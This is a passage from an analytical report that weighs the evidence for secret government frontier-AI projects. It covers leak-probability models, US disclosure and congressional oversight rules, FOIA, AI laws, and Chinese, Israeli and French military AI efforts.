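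Watching for researchers who stop publishing could still work where they have no commercial reason for silence. It would be more suspicious than silence from a company if university groups stopped publishing on a promising training method, or if Argonne National Laboratory stopped describing its language models. Argonne and Intel have published details of their work on the Aurora supercomputer, including its problems. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, the International Atomic Energy Agency already searches the scientific literature systematically when it checks for undeclared nuclear work, and monitors could do the same for AI.

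### How long a group can keep a secret

The physicist David Robert Grimes proposed a simple model of leaks in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which PLoS ONE published in 2016. Let *p* be the chance that one insider exposes the secret in a given year, whether deliberately or by accident. With *N* insiders who act independently, the chance that at least one does so is

φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

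If *N* stays the same for *t* years, the chance that the secret has come out by then is

*L* = 1 − e^(−*t*φ).

Grimes estimated *p* from three exposed secrets: the NSA's PRISM surveillance programme, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left black men's syphilis untreated. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached 50% by the time the secret came out. PRISM, with up to 30,000 insiders and about six years of secrecy, gave the lowest value of *p*, about 4 in a million per person a year.

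With 5,000 people (*N*) and a 0.000004 chance per year that any one of them exposes the secret (*p*), φ is about 0.0198. The chance of exposure over five years is then *L* = 1 − e^(−0.099), or about 9%. With 50,000 people, φ is about 0.181 and the five-year chance is 60%.

Grimes later corrected the model for groups that change in size. The original version multiplied the current year's risk by the number of years that had passed, so the chance that a secret had *already* come out could fall as insiders died. The corrected version adds up each year's risk. For a project that grows by 1,000 people a year, from 1,000 to 5,000, the original method gives a 9% chance of exposure after five years, while the corrected one gives 6%. The correction doesn't change the examples with a constant number of people.

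| Insiders | Exposures per million people a year | Chance of exposure in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 2% |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 1% |
| 5,000 | 4 | 9% |
| 5,000 | 40 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 245 | 97% |
| 50,000 | 0.4 | 9% |
| 50,000 | 4 | 60% |

The rate of 245 comes from the FBI case, in which Grimes counted only about 500 insiders. It is sixty times the PRISM rate, and using it instead changes a project of 5,000 people from fairly safe to almost certain to be exposed. Three cases that differ this much are too few to give a reliable rate.

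### Problems with the leak model

Grimes could only study secrets that came out. If many similar secrets are still hidden, the true leak rate is lower than he estimated. At a tenth of his lowest rate, a project of 50,000 people would have only a 9% chance of exposure in five years.

The large programmes in the earlier table provide a rough check on the rate of 4 in a million. At that rate, the Manhattan Project's 125,000 people would have had a 69% chance of exposure in three years, or somewhat less allowing for smaller numbers at the start. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat, with 30,000 people over 15 years, would have had an 82% chance. Neither became public in those periods. The chance of both staying secret would be only about 6%, which suggests that the rate is too high for a well-guarded state programme. But these two are famous partly because they stayed secret for so long, so they are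 biased in the opposite direction from Grimes's sample.

His count of insiders introduces an error in the other direction. The 30,000 he used for PRISM was roughly the NSA's entire workforce, and far fewer people can have known about the programme. If only 3,000 did, the rate would be about 40 in a million, and the chance that a group of 5,000 would be exposed would rise to 60%.

The model also treats all insiders alike. Differences in loyalty don't by themselves matter much, because one person with a 2% chance of leaking in a year adds about as much risk as 5,000 people with a chance of 4 in a million each. They do mean that headcount can be misleading. An agency that screens out the few likely leakers removes most of the risk, and a thousand more loyal people then add very little. (The CIA and NSA require polygraph tests of all their staff, but scientists haven't established that these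 tests are reliable.)

Differences in what people know matter more. An electrician at a secret data centre can reveal that the building is full of chips, but not what the chips are doing. If only 1,000 people in an AI project of 50,000 knew its purpose, the chance of exposure within five years would fall from 60% to 2% at the PRISM rate. Compartmentalising an AI project would be awkward, because researchers have to test the model to improve it and would notice how capable it was. But the builders and most of the technicians could work without knowing the project's purpose.

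Insiders also do not always act independently, since a controversial war or a badly handled safety incident could make many of them want to talk at once. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes secure channels and rewards for people who report secret AI projects, based on an American programme for financial whistleblowers that has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Today, someone who exposed a classified AI project to the press would be more likely to be prosecuted than rewarded.

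People in and around AI seem to talk more than the PRISM rate implies. More than two dozen sources spoke to one reporter about the companies' unreleased models. The New York Times learned of the spy agencies' secret request for chips before Congress had approved the money, and a White House spokesman complained about leaks. But officials may have wanted some of these stories published, and company employees risk much less by talking than people in a special access programme do.

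If the chance of version 1 again starts at 5%, five years without exposure lowers it to about 4.6% for a project of 5,000 people and to 2.1% for one of 50,000, assuming a leak rate of 4 in a million. At a rate of 40 in a million, the chance for the 5,000-person project would also fall to about 2.1%. The reduction would be smaller for a project that began in 2024, because there has been less time for a leak.

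All this concerns whether the public would find out about a secret AI project. A rival's intelligence service could know the project well while the public had heard nothing, as happened with the American atomic bomb.

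## What governments must disclose, and to whom

American law requires the government to tell the public very little about military and intelligence AI. Congress is entitled to much more, although details of the most sensitive programmes may go to only eight of its members. The government could therefore follow every disclosure rule and still keep an AI project entirely secret from the public.

### The yearly inventories

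A 2020 executive order and a 2022 law, the Advancing American AI Act, require most federal agencies to publish a list of their AI uses every year. The White House budget office (OMB) sets the detailed rules. According to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026), the 2025 lists contained 3,611 uses at 56 agencies, up from 1,757 the year before. Microsoft's Copilot appeared in 102 of the 2025 uses and Anthropic's Claude in 25.

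The lists are fairly informative about civilian agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to include systems still in development. For many entries, agencies also state whether they bought or built the system and what data they trained it on. A reader can search the published spreadsheets for in-house projects.

The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies don't have to report their AI uses. Other agencies leave out AI in national security systems, such as computers for intelligence work or military command. The Department of Energy reported 340 uses, but it could run a general-purpose model on a weapons laboratory's classified network without listing it. Agencies can also usually omit basic and applied research, so even an openly described research model like AuroraGPT might not appear.

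Agencies can also keep an entry off the public list if the Freedom of Information Act would let them withhold it, though not merely to avoid embarrassment. The Justice Department acknowledges that its list is incomplete for legal reasons, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) also required metrics on uses that agencies didn't list individually, but the 2025 guidance dropped that requirement.

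A secret Pentagon model wouldn't appear on these lists even if it existed, so its absence doesn't change the probability of version 1.

### The national security memorandums

President Biden's memorandum of October 2024 partly filled the gap. It required a framework for governing AI and managing its risks in national security, as ExecutiveGov's *White House Releases National Security Memorandum on AI* reported. Under the framework, defence and intelligence agencies had to keep yearly inventories of their high-impact AI uses for officials rather than the public.

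President Trump rescinded the earlier memorandum and its guidance on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives officials until 3 September to write a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and stay reasonably close to the civilian rules. NSPM-11 doesn't specify who should receive the reports or require officials to publish them.

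Trump also ordered a classified annex by the same date. Its existence is no evidence of a secret model, because presidents often attach classified annexes to national security memorandums, and Biden's had one too. The annex could still contain almost anything, including an instruction to build a general-purpose model.

Under the public text, agencies are to adapt commercial or open models, but they may develop AI internally when a commercial product doesn't suit their security needs or mission. This rule would permit an independent state model.

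The passage on purchasing is more useful. Trump gave defence and intelligence chiefs 120 days to speed up the arrival of new models and close the "capability gap" between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. He described the government as behind the public. A president can learn about any secret programme, so it is harder to argue that the speaker wasn't cleared to know. But his staff presumably drafted the sentence, and it is about the ordinary workforce, most of whom wouldn't have access to a secret model anyway. The passage also overlaps with the evidence from the NSA's fight to keep Mythos.

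### Audits of the Pentagon's AI

Congress ordered an inventory of the Pentagon's AI, separate from the civilian lists. The Pentagon's AI office delivered it in April 2021, with 685 projects and budget lines. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, has examined the inventory. The Army had 232 of the 685 entries and the Navy 215, according to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022). The Air Force had 80, the Marine Corps 33 and other defence organisations about 125.

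GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) pointed out that the Pentagon's AI inventory left out all classified work. The inventory also left out everything funded from the Pentagon's operations and maintenance accounts, and officials couldn't estimate how many projects were missing.

This was because officials compiled the inventory by searching budget documents with software, and the Pentagon hadn't fully converted the documents for those two categories into a form the software could read. GAO also surveyed 39 Pentagon organisations and found no consistent definition of AI or method of tracking it. AI is often one component of an aircraft or a sensor, and the Pentagon's budget rules don't require separate reporting of technology inside weapons. The regular technology budget had included only 135 of the 685 activities.

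Classified programmes were missing from this inventory for the same clerical reason as maintenance software, so the gaps are not evidence of concealment, and the inventory is not evidence that no secret project exists.

The Pentagon later gave OMB a high-level plan for a fuller inventory, and GAO marked that recommendation as implemented, though this doesn't show that the inventory was finished. Another recommendation, to define which offices are responsible for which AI activities, was still open in August 2026. Pentagon officials expected to address it by April 2027, five years after GAO made it.

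Senior officials may not know what the rest of the Pentagon is building. In February 2026 ExecutiveGov reported on another GAO audit, in which staff of the Pentagon's research office estimated that their data covered only 70% to 80% of ongoing technology projects. A small specialised AI system (version 4) could easily be among the rest, even if no one had tried to hide it.

An exemption from one disclosure requirement can also limit other oversight. GAO left the Pentagon out of part of a review of generative AI because that part relied on the inventories, from which the Pentagon is exempt. GAO does examine individual military purchases, and in April 2026 it reported on 13 AI acquisitions at four agencies, including the Pentagon. It has staff with high clearances and can send classified reports to Congress. But it can't sue for records about activities that the president has designated as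 foreign intelligence, so it has the least power to obtain records in the areas where a secret model might exist.

### What Congress hears

Congress often demands reports through its annual defence authorisation act. The act for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee to study systems more advanced than any that exist now, including artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027.

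The lawmakers who wrote this provision evidently thought such systems did not exist yet. Most of them wouldn't have known about a secret one, so the provision is only slight evidence against version 1.

Some members of Congress would know if the Pentagon were developing AI in a special access programme. The Pentagon can't start such a programme until it has notified the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers and waited 30 days. Every year it then has to give them a short description of each programme, its milestones, its cost so far and its estimated total cost. For a few programmes, the defence secretary can waive the full report and brief only the committees' leaders. Intelligence agencies have their own reporting duties.

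| Type of secret activity | Who in Congress hears about it |
|---|---|
| Special access programme | The armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers |
| "Waived" special access programme | The chair and the senior minority member of each of those four committees, normally eight people |
| Intelligence activity | The House and Senate intelligence committees |
| Most sensitive covert actions | The "Gang of Eight": the party leaders of both chambers and the leaders of the two intelligence committees |

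Training a model wouldn't normally count as a covert action, which American law defines as an attempt to influence events abroad without revealing the government's role. The NSA would therefore have to disclose a secret model to the full intelligence committees. If the Pentagon trained the model in a waived programme, it would have to tell only eight people. They would see the model's cost, and a $7 billion cluster of chips would be hard to present as a small research project.

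Even the Manhattan Project had overseers in Congress. In 1944, more than a year before the public knew about the atomic bomb, the War Department told a handful of congressional leaders about it because it needed them to keep approving the money.

The system has sometimes failed. In 2009 the CIA's director, Leon Panetta, told the intelligence committees about a plan to kill or capture al-Qaeda leaders that the agency had kept from them for almost eight years. The plan had never become fully operational, and it needed far less money and equipment than a frontier model does. But overseers can miss large sums too, as the NRO's unspent billions, mentioned earlier, show.

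Overseers may also hear about a programme without being able to judge it. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, attended a briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme. He then wrote to Vice President Cheney that he couldn't fully evaluate it because secrecy rules barred him from consulting his staff or a lawyer. A lawmaker briefed on a secret AI model under similar rules might not realise how it compared with Claude.

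Members of Congress who object to a secret activity can't simply reveal it, but they sometimes hint at it. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government was interpreting a surveillance law. Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had been collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

No cleared member seems to have given a comparable warning about a secret AI model. If each of eight informed members had a 1% chance per year of giving a hint that outsiders would notice, the chance that all eight would stay silent for five years would be 0.99^40, or about 67%. Their silence would then lower the 5% starting estimate for version 1 to 3.4%. If each member's chance were 0.1% per year, the estimate would fall only to 4.8%. Members would also have little reason to hint at a programme they approved of.

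### Asking for records

Even foreigners can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, which covers executive agencies but not Congress, the courts or private companies.

A request for "everything about secret AI" would get nowhere, because the staff wouldn't know where to search. A good request names an office, a type of document and a range of dates. Someone investigating a separate track might ask for:

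- the Pentagon's 2021 AI inventory, which was marked as controlled but was not classified (the marking alone doesn't justify withholding it);
- the policy on AI reporting that officials had to write by September 2026;
- the statement of work and all amendments for a particular AI contract, identified by its number;
- the electricity bills or building plans for a named government data centre.

No central office handles requests, so the requester has to write to each agency separately. An agency has 20 working days to respond and can take 10 more in unusual circumstances. In practice, complicated requests often take months or years.

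The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold several kinds of information. Exemption 1 covers properly classified records. Exemption 3 covers information that another law protects, and a 1959 law lets the NSA withhold information about its activities even when it isn't classified. Exemption 4 protects companies' confidential business information, which would cover much of what an AI developer tells the government about its models. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency is supposed to black out that part and release the rest.

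When an agency withholds a document under Exemption 1, it confirms that the document exists, which can be informative. A reply that the agency found no records does not necessarily mean that none exist, because the law lets the CIA, the NSA, the NRO and some other agencies exclude certain operational files from searches.

In the third kind of reply, the agency neither confirms nor denies that records exist. This is called a "Glomar response", after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. When a journalist asked for records of the CIA's attempts to suppress the story, it refused to confirm or deny that it had any. Agencies use this reply so that their answer is the same whether or not records exist. It therefore isn't evidence of a secret model, although people who receive one often suspect that they have found something.

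An official disclosure can defeat a Glomar response. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the CIA couldn't refuse to say whether it had records on drone strikes, because officials, including the president, had already discussed the strikes in public. The Black Vault got its documents on Sentient after the NRO acknowledged that the programme existed. A leak doesn't have the same effect. The anonymous source who told Axios that the NSA was using Mythos gave requesters no legal leverage, but an on-the-record statement by the NSA's director might have given them some. It helps to quote the official's exact words in the request.

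A requester who is refused can appeal to the agency, normally within 90 days, and then sue in federal court. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually sue without appealing. The agency has to justify what it withheld, typically with a list that describes each document and the exemption claimed for it, and the judge can read the documents in private. Judges rarely overrule officials on whether something is secret, but a lawsuit often makes an agency process a request it had left in a queue. The Intercept obtained the Pentagon AI contracts through such a lawsuit.

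A requester who wants a specific classified document can instead ask for a mandatory declassification review, in which the agency must reconsider whether the document still needs protection. An interagency panel hears appeals and has overruled agencies more often than judges have.

### The testing centre that stopped publishing

Until mid-2026 the public could also learn about companies' models from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tested them and published some of its findings. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while they carried out the new executive order on pre-release reviews. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Hindustan Times article that cites people familiar with the matter, adds that CAISI was still evaluating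 models internally. The White House had also made CAISI take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company.

The pause lasted much longer than a few weeks. In August, Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. They still hadn't resumed by 8 November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). By then the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and no permanent leader. Two former officials told the AP that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or bury findings that AI companies disliked, while others thought the closer relationship could bring the centre more money and influence.

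This silence is weaker evidence of secret government work than the missing papers on fission were for Flerov. He had no ordinary explanation for their absence, while here there are several: a dispute over who should run the tests, worries about publishing details of models that can hack, and a shortage of staff. The centre is also a very unlikely place for a secret state model. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the whole budget would buy at most 1.4% of the computing in the smaller training run considered earlier.

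The lack of published information matters more for version 3, in which the government gets early access to company models. CAISSI's reports gave the public a government assessment of some models' capabilities. Without those reports, and with the framework for pre-release reviews also unpublished, outsiders know less about which unreleased models officials have tested and what they found.

### What AI laws require

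Some newer laws make AI companies disclose information about their most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires developers that train models with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish safety information when they release a model. The largest developers must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

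Few other laws cover unreleased models, so a Californian official might learn something about one before the public did. But the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. Companies can also black out parts of their published documents to protect national security, and the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Neither state can make the Pentagon or the NSA report anything, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating federal agencies' operations.

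The European Union's AI Act is broader in most respects but has a similar gap. A company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has to document how it built the model, and if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, it also has to notify the European Commission. The act doesn't apply to AI systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor supplies them. If such a system is also used for civilian work, the act covers that use. European regulators therefore have the right to ask how Anthropic made the ordinary version of Claude, but not how it made a version that only armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

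The exemption also covers EU member states, so if France or Germany trained a model purely for its armed forces, the act would not require it to tell the Commission.

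## China and other states

There is no good public evidence that any state outside the United States has secretly built a rival to the best public models (version 1). China is the only one with enough chips to make a serious attempt. Its armed forces buy specialised AI and use Chinese companies' models, and its government has more power over those companies than Washington has over OpenAI or Anthropic. The evidence on Israel and France mostly suggests that they use adapted models and specialised systems (versions 2 and 4). Very little is public about Britain's or Russia's secret work.

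### What the Chinese military buys

Military-civil fusion is the Chinese government's policy of getting civilian companies and universities to share technology with the armed forces, and the armed forces to share theirs. In practice, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) usually has to buy technology from Chinese companies, although people sometimes take the policy to mean that it automatically has whatever those companies have. The PLA advertises many of its purchases openly.

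*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, published in September 2025 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draws on 2,857 notices of AI-related defence contracts from 2023 and 2024. China's established defence companies were the leading suppliers. Newer suppliers from outside that group won 764 contracts, equal to about a quarter of the number of notices, but the state-owned conglomerates still dominated by value, according to Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*.

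Universities are among the suppliers. Chin reports in *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* that Shanghai Jiao Tong University won 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in those two years. One was for a "kill web" at sea, a network that connects many sensors to many weapons. Others involved tracking fast-moving targets and designing underwater drones. A drone maker in Chengdu also sold the PLA a complete combat system, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s growing civilian defence AI ties will challenge US, report says*.

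*China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, examines thousands of the PLA's requests for proposals from the same two years, rather than its contract awards. The requests included projects in every domain of warfare. The PLA wanted software to support commanders' decisions, improve sensors and combine data from different sources. It also wanted deepfake tools and drone swarms, according to The Decoder.

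Counts of the PLA's AI tenders depend heavily on the search method. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) flagged 1,617 AI tenders in more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020, fewer than CSET found in two years. Datenna searched for two Chinese words that mean roughly "smart" and "intelligent", and a tender for a language model might contain neither.

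All this is good evidence for version 4 but almost none for or against version 1, because the PLA would be very unlikely to advertise for suppliers to a secret general-purpose model.

### Which language models it uses

In 2024, researchers from institutions including the PLA's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had made by fine-tuning a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama on about 100,000 military dialogues. If each dialogue contained 1,000 tokens, the fine-tuning would have taken about 8 × 10^18 FLOP, using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. A single H100 GPU could do that in under six hours.

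The PLA has since turned to Chinese models. In October 2025 Reuters reported that it had seen a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. A PLA hospital announced that it was installing a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Shanxi 100 Trust, a private technology firm with 266 employees, has clearance for classified projects and has won some of the largest contracts to build DeepSeek into PLA systems. In February 2026 the PLA banned the firm from bidding for a year for submitting false documents.

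DeepSeek and Alibaba both let anyone download some of their models. A PLA unit can therefore put one on an isolated network and fine-tune it without asking the company, and the company can't impose conditions as Anthropic did. For the same reason, the tenders don't show whether DeepSeek is working with the PLA. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that it was doing so willingly, but there is little public evidence for that.

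There is no good public evidence that the PLA has pretrained a general-purpose model, but Chinese state-backed laboratories have done so openly. Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen trained a 200-billion-parameter Chinese language model with Huawei in 2021, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes the InternLM series. These count as independent state models, but they are public and have generally trailed the best models from private Chinese companies.

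Like the Pentagon's purchases of commercial chatbots, the PLA's use of DeepSeek is only weak evidence that no better secret model exists, because the officers who write the tenders might not know about it if one did.

### Whether China could have a secret general-AI project

Chinese buyers had about 1.12 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to the Epoch AI figures used earlier. The 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would need 146,000 of them, or 13%, for 100 days. The 5 × 10^27 FLOP run would need all of them for 130 days. The larger run is closer to what China would need to rival the American models of 2027. China's stock has presumably grown since 2025, and the count may miss some smuggled chips, but a secret project on the larger scale would still have left Chinese companies noticeably short of chips.

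DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the American ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. A general shortage of chips in China could explain this, though a state project secretly taking some of them would make the shortage worse.

A less ambitious secret model would be easy to hide. DeepSeek pretrained V3, released in December 2024, on 2,048 Nvidia chips in less than two months. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the run took

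6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

less than a hundredth of the 5 × 10^26 run. At 1.3 kilowatts a chip, the cluster would draw about 2.7 megawatts, which is small enough for satellite searches to miss. China could have several secret models of this class. They would have been impressive in 2024, but they would be far behind the public frontier of late 2026.

The state has also been organising the country's computing through "Eastern Data, Western Computing", a programme begun in 2022 in which eight regional hubs are meant to move work from the crowded east to provinces with cheap land and power. If the government can direct work between data centres, it could use them for a secret training run, although a single run works badly when spread across distant sites with different kinds of chip. In 2025 Bloomberg found plans to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips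 in data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai, nearly enough for the smaller run. The plans were in public filings, and Bloomberg couldn't establish that the developers had obtained the chips.

Travel restrictions on Chinese AI experts, which some people cite as a sign of a secret project, are weak evidence of one. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs not to visit the United States, and DeepSeek reportedly took some employees' passports. But China has long controlled travel by civil servants and the staff of state companies. Even without a secret project, it has reason to worry that a foreign government or company might question, arrest or recruit its AI experts. If the chance of such restrictions is 80% with a secret project and 70% without one, observing them raises a 5% probability of a secret project only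 to 5.7%.

The leading role of private companies counts against a centralised project. Most of China's best-known AI researchers seem to work at companies that publish papers and give models away. A state that wanted one national effort would probably have moved many of them into it, as the Manhattan Project did with physicists. The government's main public plan, "AI Plus", announced in August 2025, is to get AI into factories, hospitals and offices. The plan is weaker evidence than where the researchers work, because a secret project could exist alongside it.

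China is a better candidate for version 5, in which the state directs what companies develop. According to the Financial Times, officials encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips in 2025. The training ran into persistent technical problems, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's for running the model. This attempt to influence how a company trained its next model goes further than the American export controls on finished models. But the officials were promoting a Chinese supplier, and there is no sign that they told DeepSeek what the model should be able to do.

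The tight supply of chips is the strongest evidence against version 1 in China. Suppose there were a 35% chance of seeing a supply this tight if China had a secret rival to the best American models, and a 90% chance if it didn't. The likelihood ratio would be 0.39, which lowers a starting probability of 5% to 2%. The same evidence would hardly lower the probability of a secret model that only matched the best Chinese ones, because those need less computing power.

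### The secret lithography machine

China has run at least one large secret technology project in recent years, an effort to build a chipmaking machine. The most advanced chips come from machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines, which cost around $250 million each, and it has never sold one to a customer in China.

Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported in December 2025 that a team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine early that year. The prototype filled nearly a whole factory floor, many times the space of ASML's version. It produced EUV light but hadn't yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

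The prototype came from a six-year government effort. Huawei coordinated companies and state institutes across the country, involving thousands of engineers. The team in Shenzhen included retired Chinese-born engineers from ASML, who had received large signing bonuses. One received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former colleagues who were also using aliases. Huawei kept its teams apart so that none knew what the others were doing. Many of its chip staff slept at work during the week, and those on sensitive tasks had limited phone access.

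The project needed parts that China wasn't supposed to have, so its buyers took components from older ASML machines and sometimes used chains of intermediary companies to hide the final customer. About 100 recent graduates disassembled and reassembled parts from lithography machines while a camera filmed each desk.

The prototype became public knowledge because two people with knowledge of the project described it to Reuters, and others confirmed parts of the story. Reuters also found that a former ASML department head's team in Shanghai had filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months, and that an institute in Changchun was advertising "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers. Anyone could have inferred from this public evidence that China was working on the technology, which was no secret, but not that a prototype was running. In April 2025, when the prototype was already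 running, ASML's chief executive said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV machines.

He may still be right about useful machines. A later Reuters report described the prototype as years from production. No outsider has publicly inspected it, and the Chinese authorities didn't respond to requests for comment, so the details come mostly from anonymous sources.

The case makes a hidden Chinese AI project more believable because it shows that the state can recruit scarce experts, disguise its purchases and keep thousands of people fairly quiet for years. It also gives a rough check on Grimes's leak model. If 3,000 people could have exposed the secret over six years, the chance of exposure was about 7% at a rate of 4 exposures per million people a year and about 50% at 40 per million, so the higher rate fits better. One case is very little evidence, though, especially since we know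 about it only because it leaked. Most of the thousands of engineers also probably knew much less than the team in Shenzhen did.

The prototype isn't evidence that China is secretly ahead. ASML had its first working prototype in 2001, and Chinese engineers had a finished product to copy. The project's urgency also suggests that China doesn't have a large hidden stock of advanced chips, because a government with plenty of them would still want its own factories eventually but would have less reason to hurry. The machine hasn't produced any chips, so it can't have helped to train a secret model.

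### Israel's model of spoken Arabic

Israel has the clearest public example of an intelligence agency building its own language model. *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a March 2025 +972 Magazine investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, described a model under development at Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic-intelligence unit. Three security sources confirmed that it existed. It was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the journalists couldn't establish whether the army had started to use it.

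The army had first tried to use a company's model. Soon after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, it set up a team to explore the technology, and Unit 8200 asked OpenAI for direct access to its model to run on the unit's isolated network, but OpenAI refused. The available models also couldn't handle spoken Arabic, which differs greatly from the formal Arabic of newspapers and books. Intercepted calls and messages gave the unit training data that companies lacked, because very few transcripts of such conversations are on the internet. Even a mundane call about meeting someone outside a school was useful.

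The unit lacked people who knew how to train a large model until the war in Gaza began in October 2023. Reservists then arrived from companies such as Google, Meta and Microsoft, and the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs confirmed that some of its employees had worked on the project during reserve duty. Conscription and reserve service let Israel avoid, at least for a while, the pay and recruitment problems that a secret American project would face.

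The model was meant to let officers ask questions about particular people and get answers drawn from huge amounts of surveillance data. It covered Palestinian and Lebanese dialects, according to The Jerusalem Post. Unit 8200 already had smaller models that translated conversations into Hebrew and flagged people whose words suggested anger at the occupation. Human Rights Watch objected to the use of innocent people's private conversations and to the risk that the model's errors would incriminate someone.

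One source told +972 Magazine that the training data came to 100 billion words. If each Arabic word makes two fragments, that is 200 billion fragments, about an eighty-fifth of the 17 trillion in the report's earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run. Nobody has published the model's size. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the rule of thumb gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^11) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP,

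the same as for AuroraGPT-7B. A hundred H100s could finish in about 25 days, and would fit in one room.

The base model is also unknown. A model trained only on this material would be good at Palestinian conversation but very poor at mathematics or programming. If the unit wanted broader abilities, it probably either started from a model that somebody else had pretrained or added a great deal of ordinary text to the training data. If it started from somebody else's model, the result belongs under version 2 as well as version 4. The published details don't suggest that the model rivals ChatGPT, which the unit had originally wanted.

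The Israeli army later bought access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud. It also stored intercepted Palestinian calls there until September 2025, when Microsoft cut off some of Unit 8200's services for breaking the company's terms, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians* (2025). Unit 8200, an intelligence unit, had its own language model but still relied on an American company for storage.

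The year before the investigation, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, the officer who presented himself as the project's leader, described it in a public lecture at a conference in Tel Aviv, and hardly anyone noticed. A search of English-language news that found nothing would therefore have been poor evidence that no such model existed.

### France's classified supercomputer

The French defence ministry created an AI agency, AMIAD, in May 2024. Its director, Bertrand Rondepierre, described its work to members of parliament in January 2025 (Assemblée nationale, *Audition du directeur de l’agence ministérielle pour l’intelligence artificielle de défense (AMIAD)*, 2025, transcript published by theatrum-belli.com). The agency then had 105 staff and planned to have 300 in 2026. It had delivered a chatbot for the ministry and was working on defences against drones, including a gun that helps the soldier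 aim.

AMIAD's policy combines versions 2 and 4, with the agency building some systems itself and leaving others to companies. Rondepierre said that if a company could supply something of the right quality, at the right price and in time, he had no reason to have his own team build it. He wanted the state to keep its own expertise for the most sensitive work, such as AI connected with nuclear deterrence.

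France's Ministère des Armées bought a supercomputer called Asgard from Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange to handle secret data and to train and specialise AI models. It stands at Mont-Valérien, a fort just outside Paris, and France inaugurated it in September 2025, according to OECD's *France Inaugurates Europe's Most Powerful Military AI Supercomputer* (2025). Army Recognition's *U.S. faces competition in military AI race from French Asgard* describes it as cut off from outside networks and suited to recognising targets, radar signals and underwater sounds.

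France calls Asgard the most powerful classified AI computer in Europe but hasn't disclosed its capacity. Sébastien Lecornu, then defence minister, declined to give the figure when he announced the machine (Ruitenberg, 2024, *France preps Europe’s fastest classified supercomputer for defense AI*). The budget sets a rough limit. France planned to spend about €2 billion (roughly $2.3 billion) on military AI between 2024 and 2030. At $50,000 each, that would buy 46,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of the number used in the smaller run, and leave nothing for staff, drones or software.

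Rondepierre told parliament that France wasn't operating in the same order of magnitude as the United States or China. Retraining one large language model for defence in a reasonable period would have required the whole computer he had before Asgard arrived.

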